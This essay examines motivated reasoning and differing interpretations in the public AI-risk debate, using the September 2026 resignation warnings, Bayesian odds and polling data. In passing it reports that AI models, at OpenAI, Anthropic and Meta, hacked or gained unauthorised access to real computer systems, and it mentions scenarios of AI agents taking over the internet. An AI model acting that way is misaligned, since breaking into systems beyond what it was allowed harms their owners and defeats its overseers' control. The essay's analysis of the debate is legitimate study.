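# Motivated reasoning and interpretive disagreement in the public debate about AI risk

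## One warning, several readings

Motivated reasoning occurs when a person's wish to reach a certain conclusion affects how they seek, weigh or remember evidence, usually without their noticing. Interpretive disagreement is disagreement about what a term, claim or argument means, not whether it is true. The two are easy to confuse from outside because someone who took a sentence in an unexpected sense may give the same reply as someone who does not want it to be true. Both are common in the public debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The most disputed subject in that debate is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. People on every side attribute their opponents' views to politics, money or temperament.

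A series of events in September 2026 is a convenient example because a very large audience encountered the same few sentences within a day or two and interpreted them quite differently.

### The warnings of September 2026

In July, a model being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Within weeks, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their own systems had carried out hacks, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development.

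On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030*, in International Business Times, identified that line as the one that spread. *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity*, in Mint, reported that he told the news site Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared what the pressure of a race would lead to.

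Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes later, according to the timings in Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter hostile to the warnings. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend.) "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI that outperforms the most capable human minds) and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

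Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed on Saturday 12 September with an essay calling for slower improvement in AI models. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk posted their agreement, according to TheWrap's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*. On Monday President Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Scribner (2026) counts this as his third such rebuff in three days (*Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

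### Five readings of "more than 10 per cent"

Taken at face value, Hubinger's sentence is a forecast. It gives the probability of an outcome within a set period, and a listener can ask whether that probability is too high or too low. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the foundations of modern AI, treated it as a forecast on BBC television the next day, calling the estimate "not unreasonable", according to the British magazine Prospect.

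Others heard the warning as an insider's admission. *Why are companies unable to do anything*, in Eastern Eye, gave less weight to the number than to the remark that followed it, that a leading AI developer has no plan it considers sufficient to prevent the outcome. Amuse on X objected that the press was treating a forecast as a disclosure, since Coxon had revealed no memo, dataset or hidden incident. That is a fair objection to coverage of Coxon, who was mostly predicting, but it applies less to Hubinger's remark about the missing plan, which describes the current state of work he leads.

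A third reading is that the warning is marketing. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of this might be "PR and marketing" ahead of the two companies' stock market debuts. In the same interview, which the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg relayed in *Шансът ИИ да убие хората е над 10%*, she asked why anyone would want to say such a thing and said she would urge investors to stay away, the opposite of what such marketing would be meant to achieve. In *Could AI kill us all?*, an NPR interview (Rascoe, 2026), Thomas Dekeyser of the University of Southampton made the more general point that talk of existential risk reinforces the idea that AI is immensely powerful, which helps companies seeking huge investments. Coxon had denied in advance that his thread was a marketing stunt. Whether such warnings actually benefit the people who make them is a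 separate and harder question.

The favoured reading in Washington was that the warning was a bid for regulation. Vice President JD Vance said it felt "a little bit weird" for AI companies to beg the government to regulate them, and compared the request to a Trojan horse, as CBS News reported in *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, asked why the companies needed Washington's permission to slow down at all, and Bolt (2026) repeated the challenge approvingly in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. The suspicion is that this is regulatory capture, in which established firms obtain rules that shut out their rivals. The essayist Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls this the most popular cynical explanation and rejects it, along with the explanation that the warning was marketing.

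The last reading treats the warning as sincere. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, David Karpf (2026) grants that "These guys do believe what they are saying." But he writes that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to improving its members' reasoning, and that they have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions there. He interprets the warning as a subculture's shared belief, with another round of marketing hype as a by-product.

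People who call the sentence a forecast or an admission are making a claim about what Hubinger asserted, while those who call it marketing, a bid for regulation or a creed are making a claim about why he asserted it, which leaves open whether it is true. More than one reading can be right, because someone can sincerely state a forecast that all his friends share and that also suits his employer.

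### The camps, by what they claim

The claims people make about AI are a better way to group them than the usual nicknames. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, complained that "doomers" and "optimists" misdescribe both sides, because few of those who raise safety concerns say that humanity is doomed, and most of their opponents are not especially optimistic about AI but do not expect superintelligence.

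Some people expect catastrophe by default. They think that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute state this view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Others think catastrophe is possible but manageable. Amodei wrote, in a passage quoted in Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*, that if a slowdown bought even an extra year or two for alignment work, "we could greatly reduce the risk". Hinton also told Channel 4 News, in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that he sees a significant chance of extermination but that people could still do many things to prevent it. Hubinger is harder to place, at least from one post, because "more than 10 per cent" is only a minimum. Someone who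 privately thinks 15 per cent and someone who thinks 80 could both agree with it.

A third camp doubts AI's capabilities. In August 2024, Yglesias called its members "normalizers", because they have the same arguments about AI that they had about crypto or social media. Some think AI is a bubble and some want to make money from it, but none expects it to outgrow human control. The view that AI may never amount to much has become harder to hold since a model broke into another company, though people can still doubt superintelligence, which is a more modest position.

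A fourth camp puts present harms first. Prospect lists low-quality AI-generated content, the taking of intellectual property, energy-hungry data centres, lost jobs and the growing power of a few firms. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns there that people who base rules on a future fantasy "lose sight of where the real power lies". People can hold this view and still think AI systems are formidable.

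The fifth camp fears regulation more than AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate, the United States would lose the race to China, which he called a threat to every American.

One person can belong to several camps. Karpf doubts that superintelligence is coming and worries about present harms. He wants to slow the industry by fighting data centres. That policy is close to Coxon's, but he rejects Coxon's reason for it, and he does not trust the present US government to write the rules. Vance told reporters that AI has obvious risks before he brought up the Trojan horse. Sacks said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" but also held developers responsible for making their systems safe, as CBS News reported in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. People call both Amodei and Hinton "doomers", though Amodei runs an AI company and Hinton is not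 persuaded by the argument that such a company should press on in case China gets there first.

### Five things to disagree about

People in different camps may be disagreeing about different things. Their disputes involve at least five kinds of question, each of which has to be settled differently.

1. Present facts: what is the case now, or has already happened. Have AI models broken out of tests into real computer systems? Financial Express, in *'AI could kill all humans'*, told its readers that certain worrying experiments at Anthropic were controlled tests and do not show that today's systems can escape into the real world. That is true of those experiments, but anyone who took it as true of the whole record would be wrong: Anthropic disclosed in July, as Eastern Eye notes, three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Server logs and incident reports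 settle questions like this.

2. Forecasts: what will happen, and how probably. Hubinger says more than 10 per cent within a decade; another person says less than one. Time settles forecasts in general, but it is of little use here. If the extinction comes, nobody will be left to keep score, and if it does not, a person who said 10 per cent can reply that they expected survival nine times in ten. Nearer predictions are more useful. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could become capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. That at least has a date, although "could" leaves him some room.

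3. Causes: what brings an outcome about. The Greek site Dnews, in *Πώς θα μπορούσε η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη να μας αφανίσει;*, separates two routes to extinction. In one, AI agents that can copy and improve themselves pursue goals of their own; in the other, a malicious person uses a powerful AI to make, for instance, a lethal virus. Two people may agree on the total risk and disagree about which route carries most of it, and so about the remedy. Experiments that change one condition at a time can help, as can inquiries into real incidents, but for systems that do not exist yet they help only in part.

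4. Definitions: what a word covers. "AGI", artificial general intelligence, is the notorious case, but "catastrophe" causes trouble too. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years. Amodei's well-known 25 per cent is for things going very badly, with no date in the usual report of it. The survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A person who lines these numbers up as rival answers to one question has made a mistake that no evidence about AI can correct. The cure is to agree on a sense, or to drop the word and ask again in plainer terms.

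5. Values: what matters, how much, and who may decide. Suppose two people both accept 10 per cent. One may think the gamble worth taking for the sake of cures and wealth, or to keep ahead of China, while the other thinks that nobody has the right to take it. Coxon's charge that entering the race is a gamble which "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" is of this kind, since it would stand even if the odds were a good deal better. Measurement will not settle it. Argument may move people, and where it does not, they have to bargain or vote.

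Real statements mix these. Johnson's remark about China contains a forecast (regulation would lose the race), a causal claim (haste in Congress would be the reason) and a value (losing is worse than the risk of going on), and anyone replying to him has to choose which to address.

### Misreading a claim and rejecting it

Someone who rejects a claim understands what the speaker asserted and thinks it is false or unsupported, while someone who misreads it responds to something the speaker did not assert. Karpf's essay rejects Hubinger's claim without misreading it. Karpf correctly understands that Hubinger believes there is a serious chance of extinction, but he thinks Hubinger is wrong.

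Misreadings of the same post are easy to find, and most are small. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped the "more than", which turned a floor into a point estimate. The summary of her article also made the figure conditional on a lack of proper safeguards. Hubinger attached no such condition, and adding one suggests that safeguards would remove the risk, whereas he was saying that nobody yet knows how to build them. Financial Express had to point out that the number was his personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate. His wording was easy to misread because he wrote "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone and "I personally" for the figure, and hurried readers merge the two. They also confuse his decade, which ends in 2036, with Coxon's "end of the decade", about six years earlier.

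The most common mistake is about which systems the warning covers. Both men said that present models pose little or no risk of extinction, but one commenter on Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) replied "Nope", arguing that AI does not think and only looks for the answers people want. If that is a remark about today's chatbots, it contradicts nothing that Hubinger wrote. It rejects his warning only if one also assumes that future systems will have the same limits, and the argument should be about that assumption. But Hubinger also did not explain how AI would kill everyone, according to the BBC report quoted on the same page. Readers had to supply a mechanism, and some probably rejected one that he does not believe in either.

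### How much a warning should move a listener

Suppose that a listener has read the claim correctly. How far should the warning change their mind? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4. For a claim $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

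Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior is how probable a person thinks the claim $H$ is before seeing the evidence $E$. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, which gives $P(H\mid E) = P(H)\,P(E\mid H)/P(E)$ and the same formula with "not $H$" in place of $H$. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels $P(E)$.

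Suppose the claim is that AI companies will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, and the evidence is a public warning from the head of alignment science at one of those companies. The numbers here are invented. A listener initially gives the claim a probability of 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. She thinks such a warning is 60 per cent likely if the claim is true and 20 per cent likely if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying her initial odds by 3 gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43 per cent.

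The different readings of Hubinger's post can now be restated as disagreements about that ratio. A listener who takes the post as pure marketing thinks the company's people would issue the warning whether or not the claim was true, so his ratio is 1 and he stays at 20 per cent. Karpf accuses no one of bad faith, but his reading has much the same effect, because people's warnings are little evidence of danger if they would have come to believe in it whatever the facts were. His reading also affects how to count several warnings. Coxon's and Hubinger's together would justify a ratio of 3 times 3 only if the second were as informative after the first as it would have been alone, which is doubtful because Hubinger was a colleague replying to Coxon's thread.

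A listener's final estimate depends as much on the prior as on the ratio. A listener who starts at 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99, and gives the warning the same ratio of 3 as the first listener did, ends at 3 to 99, or about 3 per cent. The two listeners understood the sentence in the same way and gave it the same weight, but they finish 40 percentage points apart.

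## Motivated reasoning and how to tell it from different prior beliefs

Bayes' rule does not explain where the two listeners' priors came from. The one who starts at 1 per cent may have studied the case for superintelligence and found it weak. He may also own shares in an AI company, or have told his friends for ten years that the subject is science fiction, and anyone who disagrees with him will be tempted to attribute his estimate to the shares. Telling motivated reasoning from an honest prior is harder than most people who make this accusation suppose, and psychologists and political scientists have argued about how to do it for more than thirty years.

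### What the term covers

The standard account of motivated reasoning is the social psychologist Ziva Kunda's 1990 paper "The case for motivated reasoning". Kunda distinguished accuracy motives, the wish to reach the true conclusion whatever it is, from directional motives, the wish to reach a particular conclusion. People who mainly want to be accurate think more carefully about the problem, while people with a directional motive search their memory and the available evidence to support the answer they want. Most writers now use "motivated reasoning" only for the directional kind.

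Kunda also argued that motivated reasoning has a limit, because people give up a conclusion they want to believe if they cannot construct a justification that they could defend to a dispassionate observer. A man who wants to think himself a good driver can dwell on his clean licence and forget the gatepost he scraped, but he will struggle to do so after three crashes in a month. The limit therefore constrains people less when the evidence is thin. Since July 2026 it has been hard to defend the belief that AI models cannot break into real computer systems, but a clever person can still build a respectable case for almost any answer to whether some future system will kill everyone.

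Motivated reasoning differs from confirmation bias, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. A researcher who is convinced that AI will kill everyone, and who would love to be wrong, can still give too much credit to arguments for her own view. The bias can also occur when people have no stake in the answer, as in a task invented by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants see four cards and have to test a rule such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other". A vowel on the back of the even-numbered card would refute the rule, but when Ragni and colleagues pooled 228 of these experiments in 2017, only about a quarter of participants had turned over the equivalent of that card.

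Dawson and colleagues (2002) had some participants test a rule they would hate to be true, such as one implying that they might die early. About half of these participants looked properly for evidence that could refute the rule, compared with roughly 15 per cent of the others. More participants were able to do this check than usually did, and disliking the conclusion led them to do it.

Lying differs from both motivated reasoning and different prior beliefs because a liar does not believe what he says. Political scientists call it "cheerleading" when someone tells a pollster something he wishes were true but knows is false. One way to detect it is to pay people for correct answers. According to *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, such payments consistently narrowed the gap between the parties in earlier experiments, though by very different amounts.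 The remaining gap presumably reflects sincere beliefs, but payment does not show whether those beliefs come from wishful thinking or from differences in what people know.

Identity-protective cognition, a phrase associated with Yale law professor Dan Kahan, is one variety of motivated reasoning. Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, which carries his answers, describes identity-protective cognition as a tendency to dismiss information that would be distressing to accept. The identity is usually membership of a group. An AI safety researcher whose friends all expect catastrophe would suffer socially for deciding that they are wrong, and so would a venture capitalist whose friends all think "doomers" are cranks.

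Group membership is hard to separate from personal conviction, though. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* makes this point about the United States, where party and political values are so closely linked that researchers can seldom tell which one a voter is defending. Karpf's claim that the Rationalists talked one another into their conclusions faces the same difficulty, since people also join a movement because they already agree with it.

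Kahan warns that an accusation of motivated reasoning is circular unless the critic identifies a specific mechanism and shows that it was operating. Otherwise, the critic's only evidence that a belief was motivated is that it was useful to the believer. A good deal of commentary on the September warnings is circular in this way.

### Where a wish can act

People's wishes can affect which evidence they look for, how they judge it and what they remember of it. Seth Herd, who worked on the brain basis of cognitive biases before moving into AI alignment in 2022, has reviewed the experiments on each of these effects with the AI debate in mind.

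The effect on choosing is fairly large. A 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues found that people picking from a list of titles choose congenial items almost twice as often as uncongenial ones. Herd finds that people typically rate congenial arguments or studies 8 to 16 per cent better, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. The results for memory are weaker. Some experiments show people recalling congenial material about 10 per cent better, others show no difference, and a few show people remembering uncongenial material better, perhaps because it annoyed them.

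The best-known experiments are Charles Taber and Milton Lodge's, reported in "Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs" (2006). They asked American undergraduates for their opinions on affirmative action and gun control, then had them rate the strength of arguments on both sides, telling them to set their feelings aside and be objective. They also timed the reading and afterwards asked the students to write down their thoughts. In another task, the students chose which arguments to read, knowing only which organisation each came from.

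Telling students to be objective had little effect. Herd puts the bias at 30 to 40 per cent among students with strong opinions and more political knowledge. These students spent 25 to 50 per cent longer on arguments they disagreed with, and used most of the extra thought to find fault. Students who knew less and cared less were more even-handed, but their thoughts still favoured their own side by around three to one.

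Prior beliefs alone could explain this, although it is natural to read it, as Taber and Lodge did, as people defending what they want to believe. A mathematics teacher who receives a proof that 1 equals 2 will spend longer on it than on a proof that 2 plus 2 equals 4, and she will spend the extra time looking for the mistake. She does this because she has an excellent reason to think there is one, even though she has no wish for the proof to fail. A student who is honestly confident that gun control saves lives has a weaker reason of the same kind to look for a flaw in an argument that it does not.

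A well-known later study extended the finding about knowledgeable students. Kahan and colleagues showed Americans a small table of results in which the raw counts suggested the wrong answer, and finding the right one required comparing proportions. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, being good with numbers helped mostly when the right answer suited the person's politics, so the most numerate people were also the most divided. Kahan called this "motivated numeracy". It implied that clever people are more prone to motivated reasoning because they are better at defending what they want to believe.

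The idea that expertise makes bias worse has not held up. Herd, who takes bias very seriously, reports that the effects behind it failed to replicate. *Bayesian or biased?* tested the same idea by comparing people's political beliefs after new information with the beliefs that an unbiased use of Bayes' rule would give. It found little evidence that people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking strayed further from those beliefs in a politically biased direction, and consistent evidence that they ended closer to them. Experts can still be biased, since on Herd's reading intelligence and subject knowledge do not usually reduce bias either. But a distinguished AI researcher's skill at arguing is not a good reason to think he is probably rationalising.

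### The same beliefs with and without a motive

The political scientist Andrew Little worked out the general form of the mathematics teacher's case in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (2021). He considers people who want both to be accurate and to reach a certain conclusion. In his model, every such person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person with no directional motive and a different prior who holds exactly the same beliefs after any evidence.

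The listener from the earlier example gives the claim prior odds of 1 to 4 and the warning a likelihood ratio of 3, so if she had no preference about the claim, she would end at odds of 3 to 4. Suppose she would much rather the claim were false, and this wish divides her odds by 3. Another listener has no stake in the claim but starts at odds of 1 to 12, a probability of about 8 per cent.

$$\text{motivated: }\ \frac14\times 3\times\frac13=\frac14\qquad\qquad\text{unmotivated: }\ \frac1{12}\times 3=\frac14$$

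Both listeners end at odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. More evidence does not separate them, because if the next item has a likelihood ratio of $L$, both multiply the same odds by $L$. Asking the motivated listener for her opinion before she hears the warning does not help either, because her wish affects that answer too. She will report 1 to 12, the same survey answer as someone who honestly started there.

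The match is exact because the motive here pushes every belief by a fixed factor. A listener who threw out unwelcome evidence and kept the rest would behave differently. Even that behavior usually has an innocent explanation, because people can honestly disagree about how much a piece of evidence is worth. Someone who thinks AI companies exaggerate everything will give Hubinger's post a likelihood ratio close to 1 even if they have no wish for a particular conclusion. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, note that an observer who knows a person's belief before and after some news cannot tell whether the change was rational unless they also know how that person interprets the news. In the experiments of *Facts Over Partisanship*, for instance, participants at first gave more weight to messages from their own political side, which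 could reflect loyalty or a rule of thumb for finding reliable sources.

A gap between parties does not prove motivated reasoning. Republicans and Democrats who read the same report about AI could change their minds by different amounts while reasoning honestly, because they have different priors or different trust in the source. Professionals also confuse prior beliefs with motivated reasoning. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, lists a person's prior beliefs as a source of partisan bias and describes them in brackets as motivated cognition.

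This does not clear people accused of motivated reasoning either. Little states explicitly that finding a "Bayesian rationalization" for someone's beliefs is no real evidence that the person lacks a directional motive. The sceptic who starts at 1 per cent can explain all his opinions by his prior, but the prior itself may still have come from his owning shares.

Even when a motivated and an unmotivated listener believe the same things, the motive matters if it also affects how the motivated listener responds to later evidence. In *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability*, Little, Schnakenberg and Turner (2022) distinguish two effects of directional motives on voters: divergence, where people with different wishes hold different beliefs, and desensitisation, where beliefs respond less to how well a politician performs. A motive that divides a listener's odds by 3 once cancels exactly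 one piece of evidence that would multiply them by 3. After six independent pieces of that strength, she is at 98 per cent, compared with 99 without the motive. A listener whose motive cancels each piece as it arrives will still be where he began. Six strong and independent pieces of evidence about human extinction are unlikely to turn up soon, so in this debate even the effect of a one-time shift could last for years.

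### Experiments that isolate the motive

If researchers cannot detect a motive from ordinary responses to evidence, they have to create one or find a case in which prior beliefs make no difference. Merola reports in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree on the need to manipulate people's wish to reach a particular conclusion experimentally. Several researchers have come close to doing this cleanly, but Merola argues that nobody has yet succeeded.

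Michael Thaler's design in *The Fake News Effect* (2020) makes people's prior beliefs irrelevant. He asked participants factual questions on politically charged subjects such as crime and immigration, and had them give the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A news source then told them the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The source either always told the truth or always said the opposite, and participants had to say how likely it was to be truthful.

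The test depends on using a number that the participant thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below. A truthful source says "higher" if the answer is above that number and a lying source says it if the answer is below, so the participant should consider both equally likely to say "higher". The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the message gives no information about whether the source is truthful, whatever the participant believed beforehand. An unmotivated person should trust "higher" and "lower" equally. Thaler's participants put more trust in whichever message moved them towards the answer they preferred.

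This is good evidence that wishes affect people's judgment, provided that people reported the true midpoint of their beliefs. Someone who gave a crime figure he thought was a little low would have a reason, unrelated to his wishes, to trust a message saying that the true figure was higher. Little and Nunnari also object that the design is far from ordinary life, since news rarely consists only of a statement that the truth lies above one's guess.

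Their own test uses realistic information and a property of Bayes' rule. Multiplying the prior odds by two likelihood ratios gives the same result in either order, so a rational person should end up with the same belief whatever order the information comes in. A motivated person's belief may depend on the order. If she learns first that her party supports a policy, she can discount the arguments against it as they come in, but if she learns this last, she has already taken them in.

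Little and Nunnari recruited 1,500 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and showed them six real state ballot propositions, including Colorado's 2024 Proposition 131 on ranked-choice voting. Each proposition had backers and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully list two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, or the other way round. Participants also read a short argument for or against each proposition, shown before or after the list at random.

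An endorsement from a participant's own party raised support by about 12 percentage points, more than twice the effect of a favourable argument. Participants also rated arguments they already agreed with about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, much as Taber and Lodge's students had done. But the endorsement had no more effect when it came first. Its estimated effect was slightly smaller in that order, and the data rule out an order effect of more than about one point. The experiment therefore found all the familiar signs of party bias but no motivated reasoning behind them.

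In a second experiment with another 1,500 people, Little and Nunnari removed the party labels and told participants to write an argument for or against a proposition, with a bonus if it was persuasive. They randomly assigned each participant a side, and also randomized whether participants learned it before or after reading four pieces of information. Those who learned their side afterwards still moved towards it, with a gap of about 7 points between people arguing for and against. The gap was nearly 12 points among those who knew their side from the start, so knowing which side they would have to defend changed how they interpreted the same information.

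The mechanism is uncertain. Only about half of the extra gap developed while people were reading, and the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. They suspect that some of the rest arose because the early group shifted its views twice, first when it learned its side and again when it wrote the argument. They also found no reliable sign that people remembered convenient facts better. An order test cannot detect a motive that has already shaped a person's prior, which Little and Nunnari think is nearly impossible to detect with any study design.

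They conclude, tentatively, that arguing sets off motivated reasoning more than party does, and that politicians and activists may be more prone to it than voters. Groenendyk and Krupnikov (2020) had also stressed context in *What Motivates Reasoning?*, arguing that people's response to new information depends on "what they imagine politics to be". If that is right, the people in the AI debate with the most reason to worry about their own motivated reasoning are those who argue about AI for a living, including Yudkowsky, Sacks, Amodei and Karpf. They have more to defend than a member of the public who half-hears the warning on the radio.

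Celniker and Ditto (2024) separated wishes from priors by measuring both. They asked people to judge the methods of scientific studies, with or without seeing the results. People who saw results that went against them rated the methods lower than people who had not seen the results. Participants' wishes affected their ratings beyond the effect of their prior beliefs. This is direct evidence for a motive, but it is weaker than evidence from an experiment that randomly assigns what people want to be true, because people who want a result may differ in other ways, such as how much they trust the field.

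In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (2026), Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski randomly assigned Americans to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, using a sham personality test as the pretext, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* Participants then judged whether statements were true, including "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece". Because the teams were random, members of Team Spain knew no more about Spain, on average, than anyone else.

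The researchers separately measured how well people could tell true statements from false ones and how readily they answered "true" in general. Across two experiments with 1,411 participants, people accepted statements that flattered their team more readily than statements that flattered the other team. Herd describes the effect as small but statistically solid. It is remarkable that the effect appeared, since participants' loyalty to their team was only a few minutes old and was based on a fake quiz.

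This seems to conflict with the null result for party endorsements. The results may differ because the Spanish statements praised the team itself, whereas an endorsement only linked a party to a dull proposition about voting rules. If so, people are more eager to protect their group's standing than its policies. Together, the experiments make it very hard to maintain that motivated reasoning is merely a matter of different priors. They do not show how much of any real disagreement motivated reasoning explains, and none of them was about AI.

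### Whether small biases compound

Herd thinks motivated reasoning could explain a great deal. He argues that laboratory studies measure each bias once, on an easy task, whereas a person forming a view about AI chooses, judges and remembers evidence over months or years, and each step starts with the evidence left by the last. He adds that bias can also come from the choice of framing, as when Joe Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for disaster and Nate Soares asks what must go right for survival, and from other people, because anyone who relies on trusted colleagues picks up their biases along with their knowledge.

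He treats each bias as a factor that multiplies the odds, like a likelihood ratio, then reduces the total because the biases do not all push the same way. He calls the results very rough and invites readers to use their own numbers. The results are for a claim that an unbiased person would consider 50 per cent likely. The last column omits the factors for framing and for other people, keeps his figures for choosing, judging and remembering, and applies the same reduction.

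| Herd's type of reasoner | His total factor | 50 per cent becomes | With three stages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful about bias | 1.39 | 58 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Careful in selecting evidence | 2.30 | 69 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Typical | 6.60 | 86 per cent | 66 per cent |
| Motivated, in an echo chamber | 44.70 | 97 per cent | 76 per cent |

Much of the total therefore comes from the parts with the least evidence. Herd found no usable experiments on framing and says his figure for it is a guess. He also guesses that social bias is about as large as a person's own bias.

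The premise that each stage contains some bias is well supported for choosing and judging evidence but doubtful for memory, where results are mixed. Little and Nunnari looked twice for a bias in memory and found no reliable effect. Treating the stages as separate also risks double counting. If people dismiss an argument as soon as they read it, they have no further chance to forget it, so a bias in judging may leave less evidence for a bias in memory to affect. Herd himself is unsure whether memory should count as a separate stage.

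His conversion of laboratory results into odds is shakier. When people choose nearly twice as many congenial articles as uncongenial ones, he treats this as a factor of 1.9 in the odds. Suppose each article has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for or against a claim, and someone reads two congenial articles for every uncongenial one. After nine articles, the surplus of three has multiplied the odds by about 1.7. After thirty, the surplus of ten has multiplied them by about 6. The factor depends on how much people read and how strong the articles are, and someone who knows that he reads selectively can allow for it. A rating 12 per cent higher on a quality scale is also not a factor of 1.12 in the odds. These errors could make his totals too small as easily as too large.

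Another premise is that the biases mostly push the same way and therefore compound. This is plausible for someone whose friends, career and hopes all favour one answer. It is less plausible for a researcher who expects catastrophe but would love to be wrong, because her beliefs and wishes pull in opposite directions. Herd does not assume that motives favour one camp. Some people want a bright future, some are attached to their theories, and others take pride in being willing to face the possibility of doom.

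Herd checks his totals against real political disputes. He cites a 57-point gap between Republicans and Democrats on whether the 2020 presidential election was stolen, and a gap of around 40 points on whether humans cause global warming. Gaps that size are consistent with large compounded biases, but also with people trusting different newspapers and having different priors. Little's result means that the size of a gap cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the comparison is a very weak check on Herd's totals.

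The remaining premise, about feedback, is probably the strongest. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had begun from opposite views of expert intuition, agreed on when it deserves trust. The field must have stable regularities, the expert must have had enough practice with them, and feedback must be quick and clear. Chess and firefighting meet these conditions, but long-range political forecasting does not. Herd groups forecasts about advanced AI with political forecasting, which is hard to dispute for forecasts about extinction. Little and Nunnari also mention recent experiments suggesting that people reason more wishfully when they are confused, which fits the idea that wishes have more influence when a question is hard.

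But the premise does not apply to every forecast about AI. Someone who said in 2025 that no AI model would break into another company's computers within two years has already found out whether he was right. A forecaster who records many such predictions can learn how often she is wrong, and in which direction. Her record is not enough to settle what happens after superintelligence, but if her errors always lean towards the answer she prefers, that is a reason to discount what she says about it.

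## Political orientation and the public's view of AI risk

Few people record their forecasts about AI, so most people's views are known only from their answers to multiple-choice polls. In the United States, these polls showed Republicans more worried than Democrats in 2023, but Democrats are now more worried. The presidency changed hands in between, so voters may be taking their opinions about AI from their party's leaders, but the polls are also consistent with explanations in which nobody does.

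### How the parties changed places

The best evidence comes from polls by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan organisation. Since 2021, Pew has repeatedly asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) gives the answers by party, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

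| Year | Republicans more concerned than excited | Democrats more concerned than excited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 per cent | 31 per cent | Republicans by 14 |
| 2022 | 45 per cent | 31 per cent | Republicans by 14 |
| 2023 | 59 per cent | 46 per cent | Republicans by 13 |
| 2024 | 55 per cent | 46 per cent | Republicans by 9 |
| 2025 | 50 per cent | 51 per cent | Democrats by 1 |
| 2026 | 49 per cent | 56 per cent | Democrats by 7 |

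Since 2023 the figure has fallen by 10 points among Republicans and risen by 10 points among Democrats, so the national figure, 52 per cent in both years, does not show either change.

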